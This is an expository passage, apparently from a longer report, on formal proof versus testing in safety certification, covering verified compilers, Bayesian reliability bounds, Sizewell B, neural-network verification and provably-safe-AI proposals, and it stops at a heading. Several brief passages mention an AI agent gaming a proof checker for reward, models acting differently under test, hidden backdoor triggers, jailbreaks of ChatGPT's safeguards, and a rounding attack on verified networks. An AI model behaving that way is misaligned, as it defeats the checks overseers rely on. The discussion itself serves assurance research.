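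Honest engineers are unlikely to write such proofs by accident, but the risk is greater when an AI agent writes the proofs and is rewarded each time the checker accepts one. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) therefore accepts a solver's answer only with a certificate, a list of small steps that a simpler checker, itself proved correct, can verify. The checkers accepted certificates for all 3,726 logical queries behind the proofs of 20 software packages. The project also found defects in five solvers, including the widely used Z3, and in three existing checkers.

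Philipp's own checker needed testing too. In one trial, a version with two of its final commands swapped passed verification, even though it printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. The proof had covered the checking but not the printing of the verdict. Philipp then extended the proof to the choice of verdict, so only the small routines that print it still have to be trusted.

### How clean the proved parts were

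Csmith ran for about six years of computer time without making the 2011 development version of CompCert produce wrong code. Yang and colleagues had found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested. These stages rearrange a program to make it faster, and CompCert's proof covers them. The comparison has limits, because Csmith did not generate programs with features such as floating-point numbers or recursion, and CompCert attempts fewer optimisations than its main rivals. *SoK* also mentions two bugs that researchers later found in proved components of CompCert. One component had an incomplete specification, and the proof of the other relied on a false axiom.

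Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on their three systems, looking specifically for protocol bugs, and found none. In four ordinary distributed systems, users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs in one year. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, since the ordinary systems are larger and have far more users. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objected that proof should be compared with other techniques given the same resources. Neither study did that, so they show that proved code can have very few bugs, but not that proof is the least resource-intensive way to achieve this.

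Some other clean results are weaker evidence for the value of proof than they seem. The attack on lean-zip found no memory errors in the program's own code, but Lean prevents most such errors in any program, proved or not. *Roughly one in twelve* describes 181 million comparisons between five ML-KEM libraries. Libcrux and another library with extensive proofs never disagreed with the rest, but neither did two libraries without such proofs, from Google and the Go project.

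When code has already been tested well, trying to prove it correct may uncover few new bugs. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports that the verification effort found documentation errors and missing safety labels but no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities, which it attributes to Rust's existing tests and analysis tools. In Microsoft's SymCrypt library, engineers attempting a proof found that a hashing routine could overwrite bytes it had just produced. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that Microsoft's own team found the same bug independently by comparing the outputs of different implementations. The case for proof is therefore strongest for code such as compiler optimisations and distributed protocols, where ordinary testing has repeatedly missed bugs.

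For a certifier, these results support dropping some tests of the proved code while keeping those at its edges. Fonseca and colleagues built test tools that skip the proved components and focus on the shim layer, the specification and the verifier. These tools detect 13 of the 16 bugs they found.

The German engine maker MTU took a similar approach when it adopted the CompCert compiler for software that controls emergency diesel generators at nuclear power plants. It used CompCert's proof to gain certification credit under IEC 60880, a standard for the most critical software in such plants. Airbus analyses the machine code from its compiler, whereas MTU's engineers relied on the proof for the stages it covers. For the rest, they used test suites and a separate tool that compares the finished machine code with the compiler's output. Yang and colleagues had found a gap in the step between the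 two. CompCert's formal description of one processor had left out the size limit on a number inside an instruction, and only the unproved assembler had caught the values that did not fit.

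## Calculating what a proof adds to a test record

Certifiers have mostly judged case by case how many tests a proof can replace, but one can also calculate how much a proof adds to a test record. Littlewood and Strigini showed that an observer with good prior reasons to trust a program can conclude more from the same test record. A proof can be one of those reasons if someone expresses the confidence it gives as a probability.

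Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, use the probability, θ, that the software has no relevant fault. Their method suits systems that act only on demand, such as the one that shuts down a nuclear reactor when something goes wrong. Software with no relevant fault never fails, so the chance that the software being assessed will run without failure for any given period is at least θ. If a system will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime, an assessor who wants to be 90% sure that it will handle them all must show either that it fails on no more than one demand in 100,000 or that θ is at least 0.9.

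θ is not the probability that the proof is valid. Strigini and Povyakalo count as a fault anything in the software that would break a safety requirement in use. The stopping-distance function has a correct proof, but it returns zero when a connector works loose, so it isn't fault-free in this sense. An assessor has to allow for a wrong specification, a false assumption and a faulty tool. Someone who is 94% sure of the specification, 97% sure of the assumptions and 99% sure of the tools, and who treats these as independent, arrives at a θ of about 0.9.

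### The worst case after a clean test run

Suppose the software has handled *n* test demands without failing. Fault-free software was certain to do so. Software that fails on each demand with probability *q* had a chance of (1 − *q*)^*n*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the expected chance of failure on the next demand:

(1 − θ) *q* (1 − *q*)^*n* / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*)^*n*)

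Nobody knows *q*, so Strigini and Povyakalo use the value that makes the result largest. A high *q* adds little to the result because the tests would almost certainly have exposed it, and a very low *q* adds little because the software would rarely fail. The result is largest for a value in between, near one failure in *n* demands.

Strigini and Povyakalo prove that spreading *q* over many values cannot make the prediction worse. If faulty programs differ in how often they fail, the ones that pass *n* tests are mostly those that seldom fail, and they will do better on the next demand than a single typical program would.

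When θ = 0.9 and *n* = 1,000, a *q* of 0.001 is close to the worst value. A program that fails this often has a 37% chance of passing all the tests. Passing them all therefore lowers the probability of a fault from 10% to 0.037/(0.9 + 0.037), or 3.9%. Multiplying by *q* gives 3.9 × 10^−5. The table shows the bound for other values of θ.

| θ | Worst value of *q* | Bound after 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
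| 0.99 | about 1 in 1,000 | 3.7 × 10^−6 (1 in 270,000) |
| 0.9 | about 1 in 960 | 3.9 × 10^−5 (1 in 25,000) |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 780 | 2.8 × 10^−4 (1 in 3,600) |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 480 | 1.1 × 10^−3 (1 in 910) |

An assessor without a proof might start by treating every chance of failure from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After *n* clean tests, the expected chance of failure is 1/(*n* + 2), or about 1.0 × 10^−3 after 1,000 tests. The assessor would need about 25,000 clean tests to reach the expected chance of failure that θ = 0.9 gives after 1,000.

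The proof and the tests make up for each other's weaknesses. Tests can hardly distinguish a perfect program from one that fails once in a million demands, whereas a good proof makes perfection likely from the start. But a mistaken proof sets no limit on how often the program fails. Without any tests, a 10% chance of a fault could therefore mean a 10% chance of failing on the first demand. A thousand tests without a failure make frequent failure very unlikely. When θ is high, halving the doubt about the proof lowers the bound about as much as doubling the number of tests.

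Strigini and Povyakalo warn against treating a uniform prior as cautious, even though it implies that a program will fail on half of its demands. Under this prior, most faulty programs fail so often that a few tests would expose them, so a short run of tests without failure makes perfection look almost certain. If the assessor in the example keeps θ at 0.9 but spreads the remaining 10% evenly over all values of *q*, the probability of failure on the next demand after 1,000 failure-free tests is 1.1 × 10^−7. That is about 350 times lower than the worst case, and the difference is due entirely to the unchecked assumption that *q* is uniformly distributed.

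After a single failure the calculation no longer holds, because the software certainly has a fault and θ falls to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as realistic because, when a product reputed to be free of design faults fails, engineers normally take it out of service until they find out why.

### A complex system with a simple one behind it

Many plants have two protection systems, or channels, either of which can shut the plant down. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Two channels that each fail on one demand in 1,000 may therefore fail together more often than the one in a million expected if their failures were independent.

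Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a design for which multiplication is justified. Channel A is complex and fails on a demand with probability *p*A. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, and *p*B is the probability that it is not. The pair can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, that it fails whenever A does. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, so it gives no clue to whether A will fail on this particular demand. The result is:

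probability that both fail ≤ *p*A × *p*B

The argument does not hold for two complex channels, because a failure of one suggests that the demand is difficult and that the other may fail too.

The result holds under several conditions:

- Either channel can make the plant safe on its own, and the two share almost no equipment.
- "Perfect" means that B never fails in a way that matters, so *p*B has to include the risk of a wrong specification.
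- The assessor's doubts about the two channels are independent.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. An assessor who sees A fail in testing may wonder whether the engineers misunderstood the plant, and so trust B less. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term, *C*, for mistakes common to both channels. In their example *p*A is 10^−3, *p*B is 10^−2 and *C* is 10^−5, so the total is about 2 × 10^−5. If better engineering cut *p*A and *p*B to 10^−4 each, their product would be 10^−8, but the total would still be slightly more than 10^−5.

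They also describe how an assessor can avoid *C* by multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. Someone who is 95% sure that *p*A is below 10^−4 and 90% sure that *p*B is below 10^−4 can be 85% sure that the pair fails less than once in 100 million demands. The calculation doesn't show how likely the pair is to fail in the other 15% of cases. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues returned to the problem in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* because an assessor's beliefs about the two channels are still not independent.

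The bound covers failures to act, but a second channel can also act when it shouldn't. On 12 May 1997 an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled several times, and its pilots were trying to recover when their main instrument screens went blank. A monitoring function treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as impossible. The aircraft was rolling that fast, so the monitor registered a fault in the data connection and reset it. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor did exactly what its designers had specified. A proof of its code would have succeeded, because the mistake was in the specification.

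### Where θ comes from

Littlewood and Rushby suggest that values of *p*B between 10^−2 and 10^−4 are credible, but admit that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities and that they have little idea what values assessors would choose. The choice matters a good deal, because lowering θ from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the bound sevenfold.

Strigini and Povyakalo see two possible sources. One is a company's record with similar products made in the same way. The other is an estimate of how many faults a program has before verification and what share the verification finds. For example, if engineers expect five faults and proof catches 98% of them, an average of 0.1 faults remain. If faults occur independently, the chance of having none is then about 90%. Both methods need past products that are known to be fault-free or whose faults have all been counted, and no amount of use can establish either.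 Strigini and Povyakalo therefore treat a product with a long clean record as almost fault-free, with a very small *q* in place of zero, and run the same worst-case calculation. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, also start from operating experience with earlier, similar systems.

Expert opinion is a poor substitute. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people estimate probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters do. Few experts see many safety-critical products, and they almost never learn a product's true failure rate. Outsiders have also found defects in the partly proved products CompCert, IronFleet and libcrux, mostly in code that the proofs did not cover. If θ were 0.9 for each whole product, all three would have defects only once in 1,000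 tries. These products are known partly for their defects, so the comparison is unfair to proof, but it shows the danger of applying a proof's θ to a whole product.

Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed an experiment to check whether such assessments predict failure-free operation. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, offer a newer method for calculating confidence from the structure of a safety argument. A better method helps assessors be consistent, but they still need evidence for the numbers they put into it.

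### When proof and tests share a mistake

The simple calculation also assumes that the tests would reveal a failure. A tester needs a way to decide whether each output is right, which engineers call an oracle. If the oracle comes from the same specification as the proof, both the proof and the tests can miss an error in that specification.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, model a program that has passed a proof and 4,602 tests and is claimed to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. Before the proof and tests, there is a 20% chance that the specification is wrong. They assume that a wrong specification lets any program pass the proof and that a wrong oracle lets any program pass the tests. If the oracle is right whenever the specification is wrong, the remaining doubt about the claim is 0.022%. If the oracle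 is always wrong when the specification is, the doubt is 9.8%, nearly 450 times as much.

In another of their examples, the proof alone and the tests alone each leave a doubt of 12%. The model gives a combined doubt of 4.5%, so the second kind of evidence is still worth having. Multiplying the two doubts would give 1.4%, which understates the combined doubt by a factor of about three.

A successful proof can even lower confidence. In one case, 10,006 clean tests had raised confidence in the claim from 80% to 99.96%, and adding a successful proof lowered it to 96.7%. The assessor had thought that even with a correct specification there was only about a 1% chance of a perfect program, so the successful proof made it more likely that the specification was loose enough to pass anything. Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts would hold quite these beliefs, but the reasoning is sound, and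 a certifier who receives an unexpectedly easy proof of a complicated program should check the specification first.

Certifiers can reduce the shared risk by asking for an oracle from a different source, such as the models RATP's own team built for Météor or the OpenSSH program Philipp used.

### Unusual conditions and attackers

The term (1 − *q*)^*n* is valid only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose a fault affects one kind of demand, which makes up one in 1,000 tests but one in ten real demands. The software will then fail 100 times more often in service than the tests suggest. Bishop and Povyakalo, in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, show how to adjust a bound when the mix of demands changes. θ needs no adjustment as long as the new use involves the same range of demands and the same correct responses. This is an advantage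 of proof for products sold for use in many settings.

Strigini and Povyakalo caution against treating the 3.9% from the worked example as the remaining chance that the software has a fault, because their worst case is worst only for predicting failures in ordinary use. A thousand random tests would almost always miss a fault that only one input in a billion billion triggers, so the chance of a fault could still be close to 10%. An attacker does not pick inputs at random, and one able to find any fault would then succeed with a probability of nearly 10%. Millions more random tests would barely change that. For a passport chip, the useful evidence is evidence that raises θ itself, including a determined search for weaknesses by people who think like attackers.

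### What the regulator accepted at Sizewell B

Britain's nuclear inspectors faced these questions over Sizewell B, a power station with a computer-based primary protection system. Littlewood took part in the debate about the system's reliability in the early 1990s, and that debate prompted the work on two channels. According to Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament, a minister had said that the primary system would protect against all faults and that a secondary system without computers would back it up for the more likely ones.

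The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code, and according to Littlewood and Rushby nobody thought it plausible to claim that all of them were correct. The system was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. Hansard's *Sizewell B*, from 1991, records that the inspectorate would not let the operator, Nuclear Electric, use the software without an acceptable safety case. The inspectorate wanted excellent production, an independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing from prototype to finished product.

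*The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes how engineers analysed the code after it was written. They used MALPAS, a set of tools for the mathematical analysis of programs. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) sets out a separate programme of tests on a representative set of the equipment.

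The inspectorate's successor, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives the figures in its guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023). The two systems together were to fail on no more than one demand in 10 million, a figure typically reached by multiplying a failure probability of 10^−3 for the primary system by 10^−4 for the secondary. The case for multiplying relied on the claim that the secondary system was simple hardware.

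Littlewood and Rushby's result supports that reasoning if the secondary's 10^−4 stands for the chance that its design is imperfect. Their allowance for common mistakes, *C*, fits less well, because at 10^−5 it is already 100 times the Sizewell B total. They think an assessor could justify a *C* as low as 10^−7 for true common causes, but that would equal the whole total and leave nothing for failures of the channels themselves. The figure of one in 10 million is therefore better read as a design target than as a measured reliability.

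Even with a proof, ONR does not accept a claim below 10^−4 for a single computer-based system, which it considers the best anyone can justify with current techniques. A statistical test needs about 46,000 demands without a failure to support that figure with 99% confidence. After the same tests, the worst-case formula would give an assessor with a θ of 0.9 an average failure chance of 8.5 × 10^−7. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the gap shows how much credit ONR withholds. That is reasonable while nobody can check θ, and ONR leaves open a lower limit if software engineering improves.

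In its guide, ONR asks for two kinds of evidence, excellence in production and independent checks of the finished product. Strength in one may reduce what inspectors expect from the other, "but both legs need to be sound". For a claim beyond 10^−4, ONR normally expects the second channel to be a simple hardware system. It says that whether two complex computer systems can count as independent "remains an open question despite significant research".

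The design for the next British reactors, at Hinkley Point C, followed the same pattern. While the design was being assessed, the designers added a non-computerised safety system, and ONR required them to show that it differed enough from the computer-based ones. Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* reports plans for the largest formal proof yet done with MALPAS. In March 2024, while functional testing was under way in Germany, ONR (2024) recorded that testing also played a significant role in the safety justification.

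## Neural networks in aircraft: what has been proved and what authorities accept

Proof and testing both become harder to use when nobody has written the program's rules. Engineers choose a neural network's layout, and a training procedure then adjusts its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, until the outputs match a large set of examples. Aircraft makers want these networks for tasks that are hard to program by hand, such as recognising obstacles in poor visibility.

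### Why coverage tells a certifier so little

The code that runs a trained network is short and ordinary: it multiplies inputs by weights, adds the results, and passes the sums from one layer of neurons to the next. DO-178C suits that code well enough, but the weights determine how the network behaves. Developers are supposed to trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and they cannot trace "turn right if an aircraft approaches from the left" to a particular weight, because thousands of weights contribute to every output.

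Structural coverage fails for a similar reason. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. In the stopping-distance example, the coverage report exposed a few lines that erased the fault log when the speed was 73. A network with a similar flaw would have no such lines, since it does the same multiplications at 73 as at 72. DO-333 does not solve the problem either, because under it, developers look for code that serves no requirement, and a network's unwanted behaviour is not in separate code.

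### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

Proof is still possible because a trained network is a fixed mathematical function. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had planned to store its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was uncomfortably large for certified hardware. As an experiment, engineers replaced the table with 45 small networks totaling less than three megabytes.

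Each network has 300 neurons and takes five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the intruder), its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The advice with the lowest score is chosen.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved properties of these networks. Each property has the same form as a contract, with a precondition that sets a range for each input and a postcondition that restricts the scores. The solver searches for an input that satisfies the precondition but violates the postcondition. If there is none, the property is proved.

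The difficulty comes from the neurons, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive ("on") or zero if it is not ("off"). If it were known which neurons were on, the network would reduce to linear equations, which are easy to solve. Otherwise the solver may have to check both cases for each neuron whose state is unknown.

Take a network with one input *x*, between −1 and 1, and two neurons. The first outputs max(0, *x*), the second outputs max(0, −*x*), and the network adds them to get *y*. The property to prove is that *y* never exceeds 1. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so from these bounds alone *y* could be as high as 2. The solver therefore splits the problem:

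- If *x* is at least 0, the second neuron outputs 0, so *y* = *x*, which is at most 1.
- If *x* is below 0, the first neuron outputs 0, so *y* = −*x*, which is again at most 1.

The two cases cover every input, so the property holds. With 300 neurons there could be 2^300 cases, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex avoids most of them by splitting only on neurons whose constraints it has to repair repeatedly. Once it had split on about a tenth of the neurons, the tighter bounds often made it unnecessary to split on the rest.

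The table shows some of the results. Times are totals for all the networks that the solver finished.

| Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder straight ahead: never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks | 8 hours |
| Intruder near, coming from the left: "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | Proved for 41 networks; 4 ran out of time | 110 hours |
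| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network; false for 35 | 23 hours |
| Large vertical separation, last advice "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | False for the 1 network tried | 11 hours |

Katz and colleagues report that the 35 failures were acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away, so the mistake was in the property. The last failure was a real discrepancy between the network and the original table, but simulations had already revealed it.

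The successful proofs cover cases that testing did not. Engineers had previously tested the collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if every encounter had gone well, the 3/*T* rule would support a claimed failure rate no lower than about one in 500,000, and only for encounters like those simulated. The proof for an intruder straight ahead covers every combination of inputs in its range. It does not show that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, because that also depends on how both aircraft move and whether the sensors are right.

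### From five numbers to a picture

ACAS Xu is an unusually easy case for writing requirements. Its inputs are physical quantities, and the table gave engineers an answer to compare with. Nobody can write down the pixel values that amount to "a runway in fog". Most proofs about image networks therefore concern local robustness. A network is robust within δ at an image *x* if it gives the same label to every image *x*′ that satisfies

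|*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ δ for every pixel value *i*.

With δ = 2/255, each colour value can change by up to 2 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The proof covers every such variation of one picture, but it doesn't show that the label was right, and it doesn't cover the next picture the camera takes.

The tools have improved a great deal since 2017. An annual competition compares them on the same questions. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools, three of which answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The next table gives the best result on five of the tasks. In the table, an answer is either a proof or a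 counterexample, and parameters are mainly weights.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Estimating the remaining life of a mechanical part | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Larger photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 178 of 200 |
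| Generating a road scene and judging the distance to a car | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |

The team that proposed both sets of photographs also entered a tool in the competition. It had removed the photographs that a simpler method could already verify. The tools would therefore do better on an ordinary selection. The last row shows that size alone does not determine the difficulty, since a network with 68 million parameters can be manageable if only five inputs vary. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters.

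Proofs about images also depend on how engineers trained the network. Ladner and colleagues describe several networks that developers trained to make proof easier. One labelled 83.5% of its test photographs correctly, and a tool could prove robustness to changes of up to 2/255 for 66% of them. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes four times as large, the figures were 57% and 35%. A developer who wants a wider guarantee may have to accept a less accurate network, which could be the worse choice for an aircraft.

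The tools make mistakes. On the main set of questions, the judges recorded one wrong or unsupported answer from the winner, α,β-CROWN, and 94 from the tool in fourth place. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, had no recorded errors. The true numbers may be higher, because the judges generally reject a claimed proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The organisers want every tool to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check, which would also make tool qualification easier.

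### When rounding breaks the proof

Most of these tools analyze a network as if computers used exact numbers, but real processors round. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004 in that order. It rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 after each addition and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which rounds up to 1.01. If a network raises an alarm when this sum exceeds 1.005, a computer that adds the small numbers first would raise it, and one that adds them last would not, even with the same weights.

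Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit this. They used small image networks and a verifier called MIPVerify, which assumes exact arithmetic but rounds in its own calculations too. The attack has three steps:

1. Darken an image until the verifier can only just prove that the network is robust there.
2. Find the permitted variation of the image that comes closest to changing the label.
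3. Make random changes of up to two ten-millionths to that variation until rounding tips it over.

Jia and Rinard tried this on 64 images with five ways of running the networks, and found a counterexample to the verifier's claim in 82 of the 320 cases. Of those 82, 32 came from the fastest method of calculation on a graphics chip, which also rounds least accurately.

An aircraft in normal flight would hardly ever meet an input so close to the edge, so the result matters most where somebody can choose the inputs. It still shows a proof's assumption failing, as with the particle strike that changes a stored number. Jia and Rinard warn that proving robustness for a slightly larger δ than necessary guarantees nothing unless someone has also bounded the rounding errors. That bound holds only for a particular way of running the network. Avionics developers are better placed than most here, because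 they decide exactly which processor and program will fly. Another solution is to restrict the network to coarse steps, so that rounding errors cannot accumulate.

In earlier competitions, the judges allowed a small numerical tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample to it could both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample has had to satisfy the original conditions exactly to overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results in borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network.

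### What EASA takes from proof and from data

EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* sets out what the agency expects of systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work in a team with them (Level 2). Guidance for more autonomous systems is to come later. The paper's central idea is learning assurance, which means showing that developers have found and corrected errors in the training process and that the network performs well enough on inputs that were not in its training data.

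Most of the evidence comes from data. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that developers must document where the data came from, check that they suit the intended use, and measure performance on independent data that reflect real operating conditions. Developers must also put numerical limits on how much worse the network could perform on new inputs, typically by combining extensive tests with theory. Robustness proofs can contribute to the theory. Developers also have to show that transferring the network to the flight computer has not degraded it, and the rounding attack makes this requirement more important.

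EASA and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace examined the role of proof in a joint study, *IPC Project ForMuLA*. In it, Collins Aerospace (2023) presented formal methods as "anticipated means of compliance" for several certification objectives. This is a weaker status than proof has under DO-333, which allows it to replace specified tests. Collins demonstrated the methods on a network that estimates a component's remaining life, and also supplied the competition's networks for that task. The properties checked include robustness and monotonicity, meaning that the estimate moves in the expected direction when a reading changes. In 2026 seven tools answered all 62 questions about these networks, so current tools can handle networks of this size.

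In 2025 EASA responded to the EU's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in notice NPA 2025-07. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the notice as the first step in a longer rulemaking task. For early projects, EASA has instead agreed special conditions with each developer, based on the concept paper.

### The FAA and the joint standard

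The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. It agreed with Collins on how to show compliance for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins submitted test results and a description of the network, its operating conditions and its training data. The function is at Level D, one step above the level for software that has no effect on safety, and the pilot can ignore the advice.

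For later projects, the FAA has told industry to set requirements for six characteristics of the finished network and supply evidence for each:

- how closely its outputs match the expected ones;
- its behaviour inside and outside its intended conditions;
- its expected error in use;
- the statistical confidence in its outputs;
- its sensitivity to small changes in the input;
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

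Proof is best suited to the fifth. It cannot establish the expected error, because that depends on how often each kind of input occurs in flight, which only representative data can show. By the 3/*T* rule, supporting an error rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 independent cases without an error.

SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe the draft as performance-based and equate safety with meeting set performance thresholds. This approach favours tests on data over proof, but a threshold on the number of errors does not limit how bad each one can be.

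The committee had aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October, EUROCAE's public programme for the working group, *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worried about the timetable, while the FAA objected that the draft focused too much on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished network. The objection has some force, because a careful process can still produce a bad network, whereas a proof or a test checks the network that will fly.

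### Monitors in flight and uses still excluded

A run-time monitor, which checks the network during flight, can provide some of the assurance that proof and testing do not. When it detects a possible problem, it passes control to a simpler function or to the pilot. It can also enforce a proof's preconditions. If a proof about ACAS Xu covers only certain distances and speeds, the monitor can check the five inputs against those ranges and reject any that fall outside them. For a camera, the monitor has to determine whether an image resembles the training data, which is itself a statistical task and just as hard to specify.

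According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA is exploring both monitors and formal methods as means of compliance. It also expects additional safety measures where nobody can fully explain a network's internal logic. But a network does not qualify for a lower assurance level merely because it is part of a larger system. In the Collins project, the FAA relied on the pilot as the safeguard. Monitors can also do harm, and one blanked the screens of the Airbus A300 while it was stalling.

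| | Level covered so far | Excluded or postponed |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper | Up to C | Networks that learn in service; methods other than supervised learning; advanced automation |
| FAA projects | Starting with low-risk uses, such as advice at Level D | Networks that learn in service |
| ED-324/ARP6983 draft | Up to C | Networks that learn in service; methods other than supervised learning; information security; human factors |

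The Level C limit keeps neural networks out of functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, where neither the available proofs nor any realistic amount of test data would be enough. But developers set the level from their own hazard assessment, so the limit protects passengers only if that assessment is right. Level C corresponds to a rating of "major", which Boeing gave to the unwanted activation of MCAS on the 737 MAX.

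## Proposals to require proof of frontier AI safety

Aviation authorities keep neural networks out of functions whose failure could be catastrophic. Some AI researchers expect frontier AI systems to become at least as dangerous as anything on an aircraft, and want developers to prove them safe before anyone may use them. Their critics doubt that a proof could cover enough of the real world to be useful.

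### An adversary better than the testers

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the most ambitious proposal in *Provably safe systems*. They expect AI to become better than any human at finding weaknesses, so no team of testers could be sure of finding them first. But no AI, however capable, can do what is provably impossible. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and a checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, takes only about 300 lines of Python. People could therefore let an AI they distrust write both a program and its proof, as long as they trusted the checker.

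Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula described in a 1998 thesis. A program comes with a proof that it obeys certain rules, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. The proposal would extend this to physical machines. In one scenario, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. The design software, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would not work without a proof of safety, so the plot could fail at any of these points. Tegmark and Omohundro compare the scheme to drug approval, except that hardware would enforce the standard automatically.

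Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect anyone to prove a language model safe, because its inner workings "appear far too messy". They would use neural networks to discover algorithms, then have AI rewrite those algorithms as ordinary code with a proof. They conjecture that this would not reduce performance, because they think a network's advantage lies in learning rather than in running what it has learned. They admit that, in one version of the idea, an AI may need human-level intelligence to write out all its own knowledge as code, so the safe version might arrive only after the dangerous one.

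They also argue that only proof is enough. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every situation the assumptions allow has a proof. So if a safety property has no proof, some allowed situation violates it, and a capable adversary may find that situation. The theorem is sound, but whether a proof exists shows whether the system is safe only if the assumptions match what can really happen. The stopping-distance proof, for instance, needs to assume an upper limit on the speed reading. Without that assumption it fails, even if the real sensor could never exceed the limit, but with it the proof succeeds even if a loose connector could cause a higher reading.

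### A model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader approach, in which either a strict proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm would be acceptable. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and Clark Barrett, a co-developer of Reluplex. Either kind of guarantee needs three components, which the table shows in weak and strong forms.

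| Component | Purpose | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts the effects of the AI's output | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited |
| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | The impressions of human judges | Comprehensive rules in a formal language |
| Verifier | Shows that the AI meets the specification, according to the world model | Improvised tests | A proof, or a sound limit on the probability of failure |

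Dalrymple and colleagues argue against relying on tests much as Littlewood and Strigini did for aircraft. Test results support a prediction only if the system will meet similar inputs in use, and a widely used AI changes the world it operates in, which can change its inputs. Two other problems are specific to AI. A model might detect that it is being tested and behave differently, and somebody could plant a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to find. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that evaluators examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

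Some proponents of requiring proof point to civil engineering as an example of what theory can do. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper understanding of structures later cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This example supports their call for better theory more than their call for guarantees, because bridge designers also rely on using more steel than their calculations require.

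### Whether anyone can model the world

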